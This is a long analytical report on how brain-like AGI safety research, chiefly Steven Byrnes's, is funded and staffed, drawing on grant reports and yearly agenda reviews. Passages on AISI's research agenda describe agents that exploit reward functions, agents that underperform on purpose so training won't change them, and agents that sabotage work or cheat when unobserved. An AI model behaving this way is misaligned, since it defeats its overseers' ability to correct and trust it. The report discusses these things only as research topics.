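The grant therefore shows that one well-informed person thought his work worth a year's support, but not whether a committee would have agreed. Winners also don't seem to have had to explain their decisions publicly, since Deere thanks Adam Gleave, who won $100,000 in 2017–18, for "generously" publishing a report on his recommendations.

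Future researchers cannot count on being funded through a donor lottery, as Byrnes was. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced that the charity had run its last donor lottery in January 2025, after sixteen lotteries with total winnings of $4.7 million since 2018. The charity said that it still believed in many of the ten projects but wanted to focus on persuading people to pledge part of their income. It had begun talks with EA Funds and CEA about their taking over the lottery. When someone asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year, Buonanno replied that Giving What We Can wouldn't run it and suggested that people might organise their own.

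### Open applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, takes open applications. A small team of managers reads the applications, discusses them and votes. The winner of a donor lottery can instead seek out people to support.

Around the time of Byrnes's first grant, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was paying for several projects about as unusual as his. Its report *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant of up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo for a PhD on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and AGI, and one of $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for work on a mathematical theory of AGI and how to align it.

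The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. Byrnes considers such work vaguely related to his own problem of proving what the entries in a learned world model mean. The fund's managers mentioned in their published case for the grant that Wentworth had already produced "a huge amount of high-quality work".

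In the same round the fund paid Adam Shimi for a year of independent research, to help him move from theoretical computer science to AI. Shimi was to work with Evan Hubinger, who was a guest manager of the fund that round and took no part in the final discussion and vote. These grants are good evidence that in 2020 and 2021 the LTFF had no general objection to independent researchers, abstract theory or comparisons with the human mind, but they don't show how it would have judged Byrnes's own plan.

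An unusual application still has a disadvantage, because managers have less to compare it with. In answers to questions about its 2023 grants, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that the team wrote out back-of-the-envelope estimates for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Similar applications often go to the same manager, who may be able to reuse an earlier estimate, such as the value of a year of independent research on language models. A manager who receives a proposal to simulate the hypothalamus has to assess it from scratch, and may need to find an outside expert first.

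The managers also had less and less time for this. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, reported in *April 2023* (Bergal 2023) that the LTFF had averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. She gave a median response time of 29 days. At the end of 2022, when less money was available for projects of this kind, the managers raised their standard for funding. Assuming their ratings were consistent, they would have turned down 28 per cent of the grants they had made if they had applied the new standard earlier in the year.

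During this period, Gunnar Zarncke, the reader with the toy-world simulation, asked on Byrnes's closing post how to apply for funding. He had found his two collaborators on LessWrong after another researcher advised him to look for some, and he thought the project fitted Byrnes's problem on social instincts. A fund like the LTFF would have been an obvious place to apply, and the group would have had an easier time before the end of 2022 than after. Because he was asking how to apply, his comment isn't evidence that any funder turned the group down.

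Grant databases have a similar limitation, because they leave out unsuccessful applicants. They also don't list every recipient. The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) said it could make anonymous grants, or refer applicants who didn't want publicity to private donors who didn't have to report anything.

A single entry can also understate a project's cost. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) report first listed $572,000 for forecasting tournaments on existential risk, then corrected the figure to $200,000 because another donor had paid the remaining $372,000. The corrected figure is just over a third of what the project cost.

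Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In the same report, she warned readers not to assume that people who had not received LTFF money were any less likely to receive money from her employer. So a researcher's absence from the LTFF's records doesn't mean that the LTFF rejected them, let alone that philanthropists in general did.

Byrnes is himself a donor on Manifund, a website where donors can choose projects to support. He wrote there that he had given $3,250 in 2023 to Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and added a token $100 to show good faith. He said he could not have entered the field without those sites and still relied heavily on readers' comments. Donations to Lightcone therefore help pay for his research, though no list of grants for brain-like AGI safety would include them.

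### Calls with topics chosen in advance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a large request for proposals, in July 2025 with over £15 million from public, philanthropic and commercial backers. The total has since reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that its own contribution is about £5.6 million and that grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

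A £1 million grant would nearly equal Byrnes's upper estimate of the world's annual spending on technical safety research unrelated to language models. But the Alignment Project also funds mathematics and economics. If some of that work counts as unrelated to language models, then his estimate may already be too low, as it starts from a tally ending in 2024.

A proposal on reward functions would have been eligible. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad goals: to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Byrnes wants a reward function that makes an agent care about people, which serves the second goal. AISI also welcomes projects that pursue either goal even if they address none of its listed problems.

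The applicant might have had to rely on that invitation. The nearest section of the agenda, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, deals with agents that exploit their reward functions and agents that underperform on purpose so that training won't change them. It also covers reward models, which developers use in RLHF to predict human ratings. Most of the section's questions are about how to detect cheating or make it harder, and none is about which reward function would give an agent decent motives.

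An applicant could test Byrnes's claim that agents trained on behaviour alone learn only to avoid getting caught. She might train small agents in a simulated world, rewarding some only for what they do and others partly for what they are thinking, and then see which of them cheat when they can't be caught. The results would also give AISI evidence about the exploitation of rewards.

Research on social instincts would have been harder to fit in. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the most promising heading by name, is about the people who supervise AI. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to ratings from people who are confident in their judgement, and whether raters do better with more time to think. It also covers people who check an AI's work for sabotage, and who may lose concentration when nearly everything they see is fine. It does not cover how the brain produces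 compassion or spite, or whether programmers could copy the circuits responsible.

The Canadian research organisation CIFAR, one of the project's backers, published the full list of fields in French. *Fonds d'alignement* (2025) lists eleven, including cryptography, game theory, learning theory and interpretability, but not neuroscience. Researchers could still have proposed a project on social instincts under AISI's general invitation, but they would have had to explain to reviewers why knowledge of the hypothalamus would make an AI safer.

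When AISI drew up the list, it deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", according to The Alignment Project's introduction to the agenda. AISI also admits that it describes some areas in more detail than others largely because its staff or their collaborators happened to have worked on them. A neglected subject has a better chance of getting onto such a list if someone who knows it well helps write the list. Byrnes's offer to help turn his eight problems into requests for proposals would be useful at that stage.

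Most applications to the Alignment Project failed before the shortlist. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 59 per cent of the shortlist. At least 700 applications failed before the shortlist, compared with 41 after it.

AISI judged the first round of applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A plan to reverse-engineer compassion might score well on innovation but could easily score poorly on feasibility, since Byrnes took more than two years to get from his first list of problems to a sketch of an answer. AISI staff helped only shortlisted applicants to refine their budgets, their plans and their account of how the research would make AI safer. Researchers whose work is far from current AI probably need that help sooner.

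Projects far from ordinary AI research could still win funding. One grant went to a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They had an advantage because economics was on the list. OpenAI, whose business is language models, also argued for supporting a broader range of work. It wrote that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, so outside researchers should do foundational and "uncorrelated" work, meaning work that won't fail for the same reasons as its own. Brain-like AGI safety fits that description fairly well. AISI expected to open the next round in the summer of 2026.

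Funding specifically for neuroscience that serves AI safety is a closer match for research on social instincts. The Foresight Institute's neurotechnology call names empathy and social cognition, so an applicant would not have to justify the choice of subject at length. The institute's *Steven Byrnes* page has a recording of his talk on the challenges of safe brain-like AGI. People there evidently know about his research, but the talk doesn't show that the institute funded it.

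### Working for Astera

Since August 2022 Byrnes has not needed grants to fund his own time. According to Astera Institute's *Astera Foundation*, the institute occasionally selects "exceptional thinkers or creatives" and typically supports them for several years with "maximum autonomy". Byrnes is one of three current fellows, along with the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and Michael Nielsen, who helped pioneer quantum computing and open science.

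A fellowship of this kind funds a person, so its holder doesn't need to justify each project. That has probably suited Byrnes. If a project grant had funded the neuroscience he put on hold in 2025, he might have had to get the funder's permission to stop, or else continue work he no longer thought most useful.

The difficulty comes earlier, because Astera chooses whom to fund. A good researcher unknown to the institute has no way to submit a proposal, and so never receives a refusal. By the time Byrnes became a fellow, he had published fifteen posts laying out a complete research programme, with a year or more of funding from elsewhere. Barnes's grant may well have also mattered because it gave Byrnes time to produce work that a later employer could judge.

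Astera is an unusual employer for a safety researcher like Byrnes because it also wants to build the kind of system he worries about. Astera Institute's *Program Update* describes one division that is trying to build AI systems that learn as humans do and another that studies how the brain produces intelligence. Its *Neuro & AGI* acknowledges "a real risk" that AI could destroy what people care about. Byrnes's fellowship is separate from the programme's own safety effort, which is under a team called Simplex.

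The institute might press him to reach comfortable conclusions, or he might soften them without being asked. His published work shows little sign of either. He is pessimistic about both of his design aims, which would be unwelcome news to someone building a brain-like AGI, and he has been blunt about other builders' safety proposals. His independence would be tested more if he were to publish a detailed criticism of Astera's own AGI work, or if he found something that would help his colleagues build AGI faster but that he thought too dangerous to share. Astera's own phrase, "maximum autonomy", is hard for outsiders to check.

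Working close to AI developers could also be useful. If Byrnes finds a good reward function, somebody will have to try it in a real system, and few organisations would have more reason to do so than one already building AI on principles from neuroscience.

His dependence on a single employer is a plainer problem. Astera Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist* puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion, so it is unlikely to run out of money. But it could change its priorities, and the field's main researcher would then need a new income. The lottery that first supported him has closed. He could apply to an open fund, where his long record would help, or answer a call such as AISI's, where he would have to fit his research to its topics. He is much better known than in 2021 and would probably find something, but he might well lose time to applications.

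His publishing habits would make some of those applications harder, because a researcher with few recent journal papers starts at a disadvantage with an ordinary science funder, whose reviewers may never have read the Alignment Forum. In his comment on Manifund, he said he sometimes considers publishing in peer-reviewed journals but decides against it each time he thinks it through. He did plan a journal paper for 2025. Astera now has a policy that its time and money will "never go toward journal publications", because it wants everything it funds to be open, but Byrnes's reluctance does not come from that policy.

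Byrnes already works on brain-like AGI safety full-time, so a grant to him would mostly save Astera money. It could pay for an assistant or an experiment, but he has said he doesn't want to hire or supervise anyone. A donor who wants the field to grow would add more research by giving the same sum to somebody like Zarncke or the tired software engineer, provided the donor could tell whether the work was any good.

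## Head counts: how many people work on it, and how other small programmes fared

The best public evidence of how many people work on the safety of brain-like AGI is a yearly list of research programmes in technical AI safety, with a guess at how many people work on each. The guesses are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. Gavin, who signed the 2023 list with only his first name, reasoned that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. Two updates followed, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

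| Year | Name of the entry | FTEs | People named | Funder named | Time spent per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Social-instinct AGI | 1 | Byrnes | Astera | Not given |
| 2024 | Social-instinct AGI | 1 | Byrnes | Astera | About an hour |
| 2025 | Brainlike-AGI Safety | 1–5 | Byrnes | Astera | About two hours |

The change from 1 to 1–5 probably doesn't mean anyone joined. Arb Research gives most small programmes a range, and Byrnes is still the only person it names. It also reorganised the list in 2025 to group work more by type of solution and less by its leader's charisma, so papers by people who have never worked with Byrnes can now appear under the same heading as his.

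### How far to trust the numbers

The reviewers make modest claims for their figures. They describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover, and they use only public information. Gavin included a programme if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He expected his finished list to contain more than ten false claims. His entry for Byrnes leaves that year's publications blank, although Byrnes had published at least two relevant posts that spring.

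In 2024 the reviewers left Byrnes out. He pointed this out in a comment, adding that it was fine because nobody can cover everything, and they put him back. When a programme has only one researcher, overlooking that person means overlooking the whole field. The lists of people thanked for comments suggest how it happened, since Byrnes is among them in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024.

Other people corrected their own entries too. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agency, told the 2024 reviewers to list his group at 2 FTEs, averaged over the year. A commenter on the 2023 list gave a figure of 4 to 8 full-time people for a programme on causal models of agents, depending on how one counts PhD students who spend part of their time on it.

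A more worrying mistake turned up in 2025, when someone from AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, complained that the three publications listed for the company had invented titles, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that apparently didn't exist, with a URL that looked like a language model's placeholder. Arb Research had used language models to sort and format material, one simple task at a time, with people checking the results. The list now has the correct titles. The mistake shows that the checking had gaps, though it concerned titles and not staffing.

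The largest figures vary the most from year to year. The reviewers put prosaic alignment, the adjustment of language models after pretraining, at roughly 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and "more than 500 in some sense" in 2025. The boundary between safety work and ordinary product work is vague, and the reviewers seem to have drawn it in different places, since it is very unlikely that half the people left.

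None of this casts much doubt on the figure of 1 for Byrnes, whose own yearly reviews confirm that he works on the programme full-time. The reviewers are more likely to have missed someone else, because academics who don't use the vocabulary of AI safety are hard for them to find. They also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that already lends itself to papers, so they would miss a neuroscientist working out a theory of compassion in private notes.

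The other programmes give the number some scale.

| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shard theory | 4 | 1–10 | No separate entry |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | About 11 | 1–10 | No public output |
| AE Studio | No entry | 1–10 | 15 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | About 6, in two programmes | 10–50 | 10–100 |
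| Reinforcement-learning safety | No matching entry | No matching entry | 20–70 |
| Reverse-engineering of networks | About 80 | 100+ | 100–200 |

Even if five people work on brain-like AGI safety, at least twenty times as many are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. If Byrnes is the only one, the ratio could be 200 to 1. The rows are not perfectly comparable across years, because the reviewers kept merging and splitting categories, and one person can appear in several.

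### A strict count and a broad one

A strict count includes only people whose main work is the programme Byrnes laid out. By that standard, the reviews identify one person in all three years.

A broad count could start with the other authors whose work Arb Research lists under brain-like AGI safety. Seth Herd wrote about "System 2 alignment", which uses an AI's slower, deliberate reasoning to keep its behaviour aligned. His other essays in the review are about what happens when a language model gains memory or starts to reason about its goals, so his subject is mainly AGI built from language models. He and Byrnes are both interested in how minds work, but they expect different kinds of AGI.

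Andreas Stuhlmüller argued for "System 2 learning" as an alternative to reinforcement learning. In 2023 Gavin had listed him at Elicit, a company that promotes supervising the steps of an AI's reasoning instead of its results. His argument is relevant to brain-like AGI because Byrnes thinks the brain uses reinforcement learning to make choices. But Stuhlmüller recommends avoiding the kind of system that Byrnes wants to make safe.

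Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead come closest, though one paper is far less work than a full-time post. Their paper proposes an "affective-taxis hypothesis" for alignment. Taxis is movement towards or away from something, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar, and they aim to explain values through feelings that steer an animal in a similar way. This is a theory of where motives come from, which Byrnes also wants.

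These four and Byrnes make five people, which happens to match the top of Arb Research's range. But they would amount to five FTEs only if all of them worked on nothing else, and at least Herd and Stuhlmüller clearly have other work.

The next candidates are about 4 FTEs whom Arb Research lists separately, under "human inductive biases". They look for connections between how people and neural networks learn. Their reasoning sounds a lot like Byrnes's: people learn trust and honesty, so if researchers understood how, they might get AI systems to learn them too. But most of the group's listed papers are about matching today's networks to human perception and judgement, and none is about the hypothalamus or the brain's reward function.

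AE Studio adds another 15. It looks for promising ideas that others have overlooked. One of its projects, self-other overlap, trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. The project was inspired by research on empathy, so it is related to Byrnes's work on social instincts. But the method is applied to existing language models, and the titles of the company's other two listed papers both mention large language models. Arb Research also lists Gunnar Zarncke under this heading, the reader who once asked Byrnes how to get funding for simulating instincts in a toy world. He may well have found a place to work, even if not on that project.

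Adding all of these to Arb Research's 1–5 gives a broad count of 20 to 24. AE Studio accounts for nearly two-thirds or more of that count, and its staff work on many things besides empathy. The total is a fair estimate of how many people do safety research that draws in some way on human minds, but it would be misleading as a count of people working on brain-like AGI safety.

A broad count needs an explicit limit, because a looser definition could also take in reinforcement-learning safety. That category has 20–70 FTEs, and Arb Research lists Byrnes there too, along with his request for a field of reward function design. Counting everyone under that heading could raise the total to about 90. Most of those researchers study other problems, such as learned reward functions that are accurate in training but fail afterwards, or agents that should ask for help before doing something irreversible.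 Some of their results would be useful for a brain-like AGI, but they didn't set out to make one safe.

A single person's work can also be hard to classify. Roland Pihlakas studies homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as water and temperature within a healthy range. A thirsty person benefits from one glass of water but not from fifty, so a reward that keeps rising with every glass doesn't match the need. A commenter on the 2025 review described this idea as essentially about reward functions in the brain, which would put it within Byrnes's interests. Arb Research files Pihlakas's papers, some of which test language models, under "mild optimisation", the effort to make AIs settle for enough instead of the maximum.

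Several of the eight problems on Byrnes's list have had their own staff, under other names. Gavin estimated that concept extrapolation, the problem of applying old concepts to new cases, had about 4 FTEs in 2023, but named only Stuart Armstrong. There was no entry for it in 2024. By 2025 Armstrong was listed under methods for guiding language models during pretraining, and one of his listed papers was about stopping users from tricking such models into misbehaving. Concept extrapolation, which Byrnes gives five stars, therefore seems to have lost most of its visible staff, and a head count of brain-like AGI safety alone would not show this.

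### What share of the money goes to it

Byrnes guessed that well under 1 per cent of the roughly $150 million spent each year on AGI safety, or less than $1.5 million, goes to technical work unrelated to language models. At an assumed $200,000 per researcher, $1.5 million would pay for seven or eight people. One researcher on brain-like AGI would account for about 0.13 per cent of the field's spending.

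The 2024 review also recorded publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, which allows a rough check of Byrnes's guess. The learning-theoretic agenda and two other small theory programmes had received a total of $238,000. Spread evenly over two years, that is $119,000 a year, or 0.08 per cent of $150 million. The Alignment Research Center's theory group, which tries to give formal explanations of what neural networks do, had received $1.7 million. Adding half of that brings the yearly total to $969,000, or about 0.65 per cent, which is so far consistent with Byrnes's guess.

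Byrnes's figure of "well under 1%" is too low if guaranteed-safe AI counts as well. This programme aims for AI that produces code or plans mathematically guaranteed, relative to a formal model of the world, to meet a safety specification. It had more than $10 million in announced funding over the same two years. Adding half of that, for one year, would raise the yearly sum to about $6 million, or 4 per cent of the total. Byrnes may have excluded the programme because some of its research uses language models, for example to write and verify programs. His figure is believable for research that doesn't involve language models, but not for all research outside the mainstream.

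The $150 million figure depends just as much on definitions. If the roughly 1,000 people whom Gavin counted in prosaic alignment cost $150,000 each, they alone would account for the entire sum, so the figure must rest on a much narrower definition of who does safety research. Gavin also valued the computing power that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team at around $100 million, two-thirds of Byrnes's total. That team no longer exists, and a commenter in 2024 recalled that Jan Leike, one of its leaders, had accused OpenAI of not delivering the computing power, so counting the promised amount would overstate what was spent.

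A newer total is hard to find because Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025, though it estimates that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year. If spending grew at that rate from $150 million in 2024, it would reach $180 million in 2025 and $216 million in 2026, and 1 per cent of the 2026 figure would be about $2.2 million. Actual spending may well have grown faster. Arb Research's list includes one call by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, that offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, and the Alignment Project has raised £27 million since. Brain-like AGI safety's share of funding has shrunk unless some of the new money went to it.

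### Ways in for newcomers

Programmes grow mostly by taking on newcomers. AI safety as a whole offers them many places to start, and one commenter on the 2025 review listed eight with no selection process. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, is probably the best-known selective route. Gavin thought that it worked well on average, with a lot of variation, and that it was still short of money after a $185,000 grant.

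The three reviews mention no mentor, fellowship or course dedicated to brain-like AGI safety. Byrnes doesn't want to supervise anyone, though his introductory series partly serves as a course.

MATS was one of four funders of the learning-theoretic agenda in 2023, and in 2024 it passed Open Philanthropy money on to shard theory, the other comparison programme. PIBBSS, a fellowship for people who study intelligence in living things and societies, might suit a neuroscientist better than MATS. Gavin credited PIBBSS with bringing new kinds of people into the field, but didn't connect any of them with Byrnes's programme.

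In a subject that needs no laboratory, a researcher with a modest grant and a willingness to teach can evidently gather a handful of colleagues, as Altair did. His small theoretical group had 2 FTEs in 2024 and $60,000 in announced funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then ran a fellowship, called Dovetail, and published a retrospective on it. The four people named beside him in 2024 all appear again in 2025 among the researchers working on the foundations of agency, though we can't tell from the names how many hours each of them works.

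### What happened to shard theory

Shard theory is the closest comparison, because it also took people as its model for AGI. Its central idea is that training leaves an agent with many partial influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal. Each shard is active in some situations. A man walking past a bakery might have one shard that pulls him towards the cake and another that pulls him towards keeping his promise to be home by six. If AIs form their motives like this too, designers don't need a perfect goal, as long as training gives human-friendly shards enough influence over what the agent does.

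Byrnes and the shard theorists both start from people and are interested in learning from reward. Byrnes wants to know which inborn circuits supply the rewards, and the shard theorists want to know what develops inside the learner as a result. The second question is much easier to study in an artificial network than in a person, because researchers can inspect and change every connection in the network.

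Gavin put shard theory at 4 FTEs in 2023 and named two people, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. Both also appeared elsewhere on his list, Pope for studying how to supervise AIs that improve other AIs, and Turner for activation engineering, which steers a network's output by changing its internal signals while it runs. So even at its height, shard theory probably had fewer than 4 FTEs to itself. Gavin already admired it for its "really solid empirical stuff" rather than for any discovery about people.

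A year later the entry was titled "(Descendents of) shard theory", with a note that it was now more of an empirical machine-learning programme. The entry listed 1–10 FTEs, six names and more than $581,000 in announced funding from Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and donors on Manifund. One of its three listed publications was still about whether shard theory is true of humans. Another introduced gradient routing. When a network learns, a signal called the gradient determines how each connection changes. Gradient routing blocks parts of that signal so that the network learns a chosen skill only in a chosen region. Developers can later remove the skill by deleting that region.

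In 2025 shard theory no longer had a separate entry. Turner was at Google DeepMind, and Arb Research lists him under two lines of research on language models. One is inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training to misbehave in a mild way. The hope is that the model won't become inclined to misbehave in general, because it was following an instruction. The other studies whether stories about wicked AIs in the training data make AIs wicked. Alex Cloud, who had joined by 2024, also appears under inoculation prompting, and under the removal of dangerous knowledge from models, which now includes gradient routing. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, another of the six, seems to have continued with Cloud on a research agenda that grew out of gradient routing.

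The shard theory researchers mostly stayed in AI safety and their methods survived, but the effort to learn from human minds faded. That may not be a failure, since Turner and Cloud may have concluded that experiments on networks were the best way to pursue the original question, and their techniques may help people sooner than a theory of shards would have. But it is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that Byrnes's programme will grow. Shard theory had more people than he does, several funders and a supply of trainees, yet within two years most of its visible work was about language models.

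Cognitive emulation had a similar history. The company Conjecture wanted to restrict AIs to imitating human reasoning, on the theory that a system using people's rules of thumb would be less likely to go to extremes. Gavin estimated that about 11 people worked there in 2023, with millions of dollars in funding from private investors. The estimate fell to 1–10 in 2024, and in 2025 Arb Research moved the programme to its list of programmes with no public output. Conjecture may still be working on it in private.

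### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda took neither path. It aims at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both people and AIs and define precisely what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Kosoy thinks plain language models will not transform the world unless they are internally doing something like reinforcement learning, so she has had little reason to switch.

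Kosoy's programme has grown slowly, from 2 FTEs in 2023 to 3 in 2024 and 2025. She was the only person named in 2023 and one of three named in 2025. Other authors have also begun to publish work on it, including an introduction to one of its main ideas.

Money doesn't fully explain the pace. The agenda's announced funding for 2023 and 2024 was only $123,000, which would hardly support three people, but by 2025 it had more prominent backers, including the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's support was indirect, at least in 2024, because it was for Kosoy's work on guaranteed-safe AI. The programme is barely larger than one funded only by Astera, despite having four funders.

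### Why it has stayed so small

Having a single funder is a weak explanation on its own, because AE Studio pays for its own safety research and still went from 1–10 FTEs to 15. The type of funding Astera provides probably matters more than the number of other funders. A fellowship pays one person to work on what he likes and doesn't create a position for a second.

Guaranteed-safe AI shows how different the result can be when a funder sets out to build a field. It grew even though it was abstract and a long way from commercial AI. In 2023 Gavin listed two forerunners with about 6 FTEs between them, both figures marked as doubtful. He put the resources behind one of them very roughly at £50 million, with the British state among its backers. The merged programme had 10–50 FTEs in 2024 and 10–100 in 2025. Part of that rise comes from merging categories and from the wide ranges, and the programme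 also had famous supporters such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The skills needed for brain-like AGI safety are uncommon, but they don't seem to be the main obstacle. The 2024 review lists 10–50 FTEs around the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, whose group studies how networks learn, partly for what this reveals about biology. Only some of the research relates to safety, and one of the listed papers is about why animals need reward shaping. Still, this one group includes more than a few people who can think about brains and learning algorithms together. Byrnes was a physicist who learned neuroscience in his spare time. Willingness is harder to find, since a neuroscientist with an academic career has little to gain from a subject with no jobs.

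The attraction of language models is a better-supported explanation. Turner, Cloud and Armstrong all moved towards them, and the largest programmes in the reviews study them. But it can't be the full explanation, because reinforcement-learning safety has at least 20 people, and much of that work doesn't need language models. Unlike Byrnes, those researchers can train a small agent in an afternoon and see whether it cheats.

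Fast feedback and language models are hard to separate, since much of the appeal of language models is that anyone can experiment on them today. In 2023 Gavin suspected that enough people were already reverse-engineering networks, but he called this work an excellent way into the field because it had so many "pre-chewed" projects for beginners. The reviews suggest that theoretical programmes without such projects tend to stay small, whatever their subject. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions had about 2 FTEs in 2023 and 1–10 in each of the next two years, and Kosoy's work has never had more than 3.

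On this evidence, brain-like AGI safety is about as small as one would expect of a theoretical programme with slow feedback and no positions for beginners. The comparison also suggests that reward function design could grow first, because it allows quick experiments on small agents and 20–70 people in neighbouring fields already know how to run them. Reverse-engineering social instincts won't offer similar experiments until the neuroscience improves, so a funder who wanted more people on it would have to pay them while they waited for results and find someone other than Byrnes to supervise them.

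## Written reviews and criticisms by other researchers

The annual agenda reviews have a field for published criticism of each programme. For Byrnes's programme, the 2023 review had a question mark in this field and the 2024 review had "Not found". In 2025 Arb Research listed one name, Tsvi BT, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong.

Arb Research lists a critic of Byrnes's work but doesn't summarise his criticism, and the entry's format has no place for replies. The critic might think that Byrnes is wrong about the brain, that human instincts are a poor model for a machine, or that the work will take too long. A funder would want to know which, since the first objection would undermine most of the programme, while the last might be a reason to hire more people.

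Other programmes also have little published criticism. In its review, Arb Research lists four critiques of guaranteed-safe AI but none of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data and employs the equivalent of 30–60 full-time staff. It calls critiques of "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's programme to build powerful AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, "hard to find" and suggests a forum comment and a discussion instead. The Gates Foundation is among that programme's funders. A lack of critiques in the review is therefore weak evidence that researchers have rejected a programme, or even that it is little known.

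Byrnes's choice of where to publish probably hasn't helped the series attract written reviews. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he says a number of people wanted to cite the series but couldn't or wouldn't put Alignment Forum posts in a bibliography. He made the 200-page preprint partly for them. Academics can now cite the series more easily, but a preprint doesn't go through a journal's peer review.

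Byrnes does get criticism informally. His coworker Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of the posts on sympathy and approval, and Byrnes completely rethought and rewrote them. Sharmake Farah's sceptical questions in comment threads led Byrnes to write two more posts, including the one about the approval button. Since Herd found such a serious mistake, more careful readers might well find others.

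### Praise from readers and interviewers

LessWrong's editors featured the closing post of the 2022 series. They normally feature the first post to recommend a whole series, but they thought this one tied the series together well and gave readers a roadmap for further work. The comments also include praise for Byrnes's honesty in listing his own neuroscience among the things to check. These are good reasons to recommend the post, but they don't establish that its argument is correct.

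One commenter expressed "big agreement" on the problem of human social instincts, pushed for funding, and called the work incredibly important. The commenter wrote that posts they expected to publish that summer would make the reasons obvious. They were already working on related ideas, and they didn't examine in the comment whether the proposed brain circuits exist.

Approval on a forum is weak evidence that research is sound, because few readers can check a claim about the hypothalamus, and people who give up on a fifteen-post series rarely explain why. Many of Byrnes's admirers probably support his work without knowing enough to judge it. In the comments on his 2025 review, Byrnes told another researcher that his own gut reaction was to cheer them on, but that this might be "more tribal affiliation than considered opinion". His considered opinion was that he didn't know, because the work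 was outside his area.

Byrnes has also received attention from podcasts. Brain Inspired, a show about neuroscience and AI, discussed his series for an hour and a half in *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022). A later interviewer, Liron Shapira, was more effusive, calling Byrnes "one of the most rigorous thinkers working on the technical AI alignment problem" in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. A good interviewer can expose a weak argument, but checking the neuroscience would require reading the experiments behind it.

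### The neuroscience may be wrong

Adam Marblestone's essay in Asterisk comes closest to a scientific assessment. Marblestone was sympathetic from the start. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex, and Byrnes thanks him among his collaborators and test-readers. Even so, Marblestone carefully separates the evidence from the guesswork.

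In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that Byrnes's theory predicts this, because a general-purpose learning system can repeat a fairly simple design, while a system of inborn drives needs many specialized parts. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many kinds of cell even if Byrnes were wrong about rewards.

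Birdsong is more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on both learning and social context, as Byrnes thinks many human rewards do. But this evidence falls far short of showing that a circuit responds to the thought of a friend's disapproval.

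Byrnes also proposes that the human brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each learning to predict a different inborn signal. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This supports the idea of several specialised teaching signals, but it is little evidence of how many such signals humans have or what they are for.

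Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples of a social instinct. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but has no other reason to think it is in trouble. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo might be enough to trigger it. A Thought Assessor would then learn to predict the reaction in more abstract situations, so that an adult laughs at a joke or an awkward remark. Marblestone says researchers have found the relevant circuits in tickled rats. That supports Byrnes's claim about the circuit, but not his claim that learning extends the reaction to jokes.

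Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". He says Byrnes hasn't fully worked out how the Thought Assessors fit the brain's anatomy or how particular social instincts arise, in either biological or algorithmic terms. He thinks testing these ideas without a better map of the brain would be somewhat like searching without knowing what to look for.

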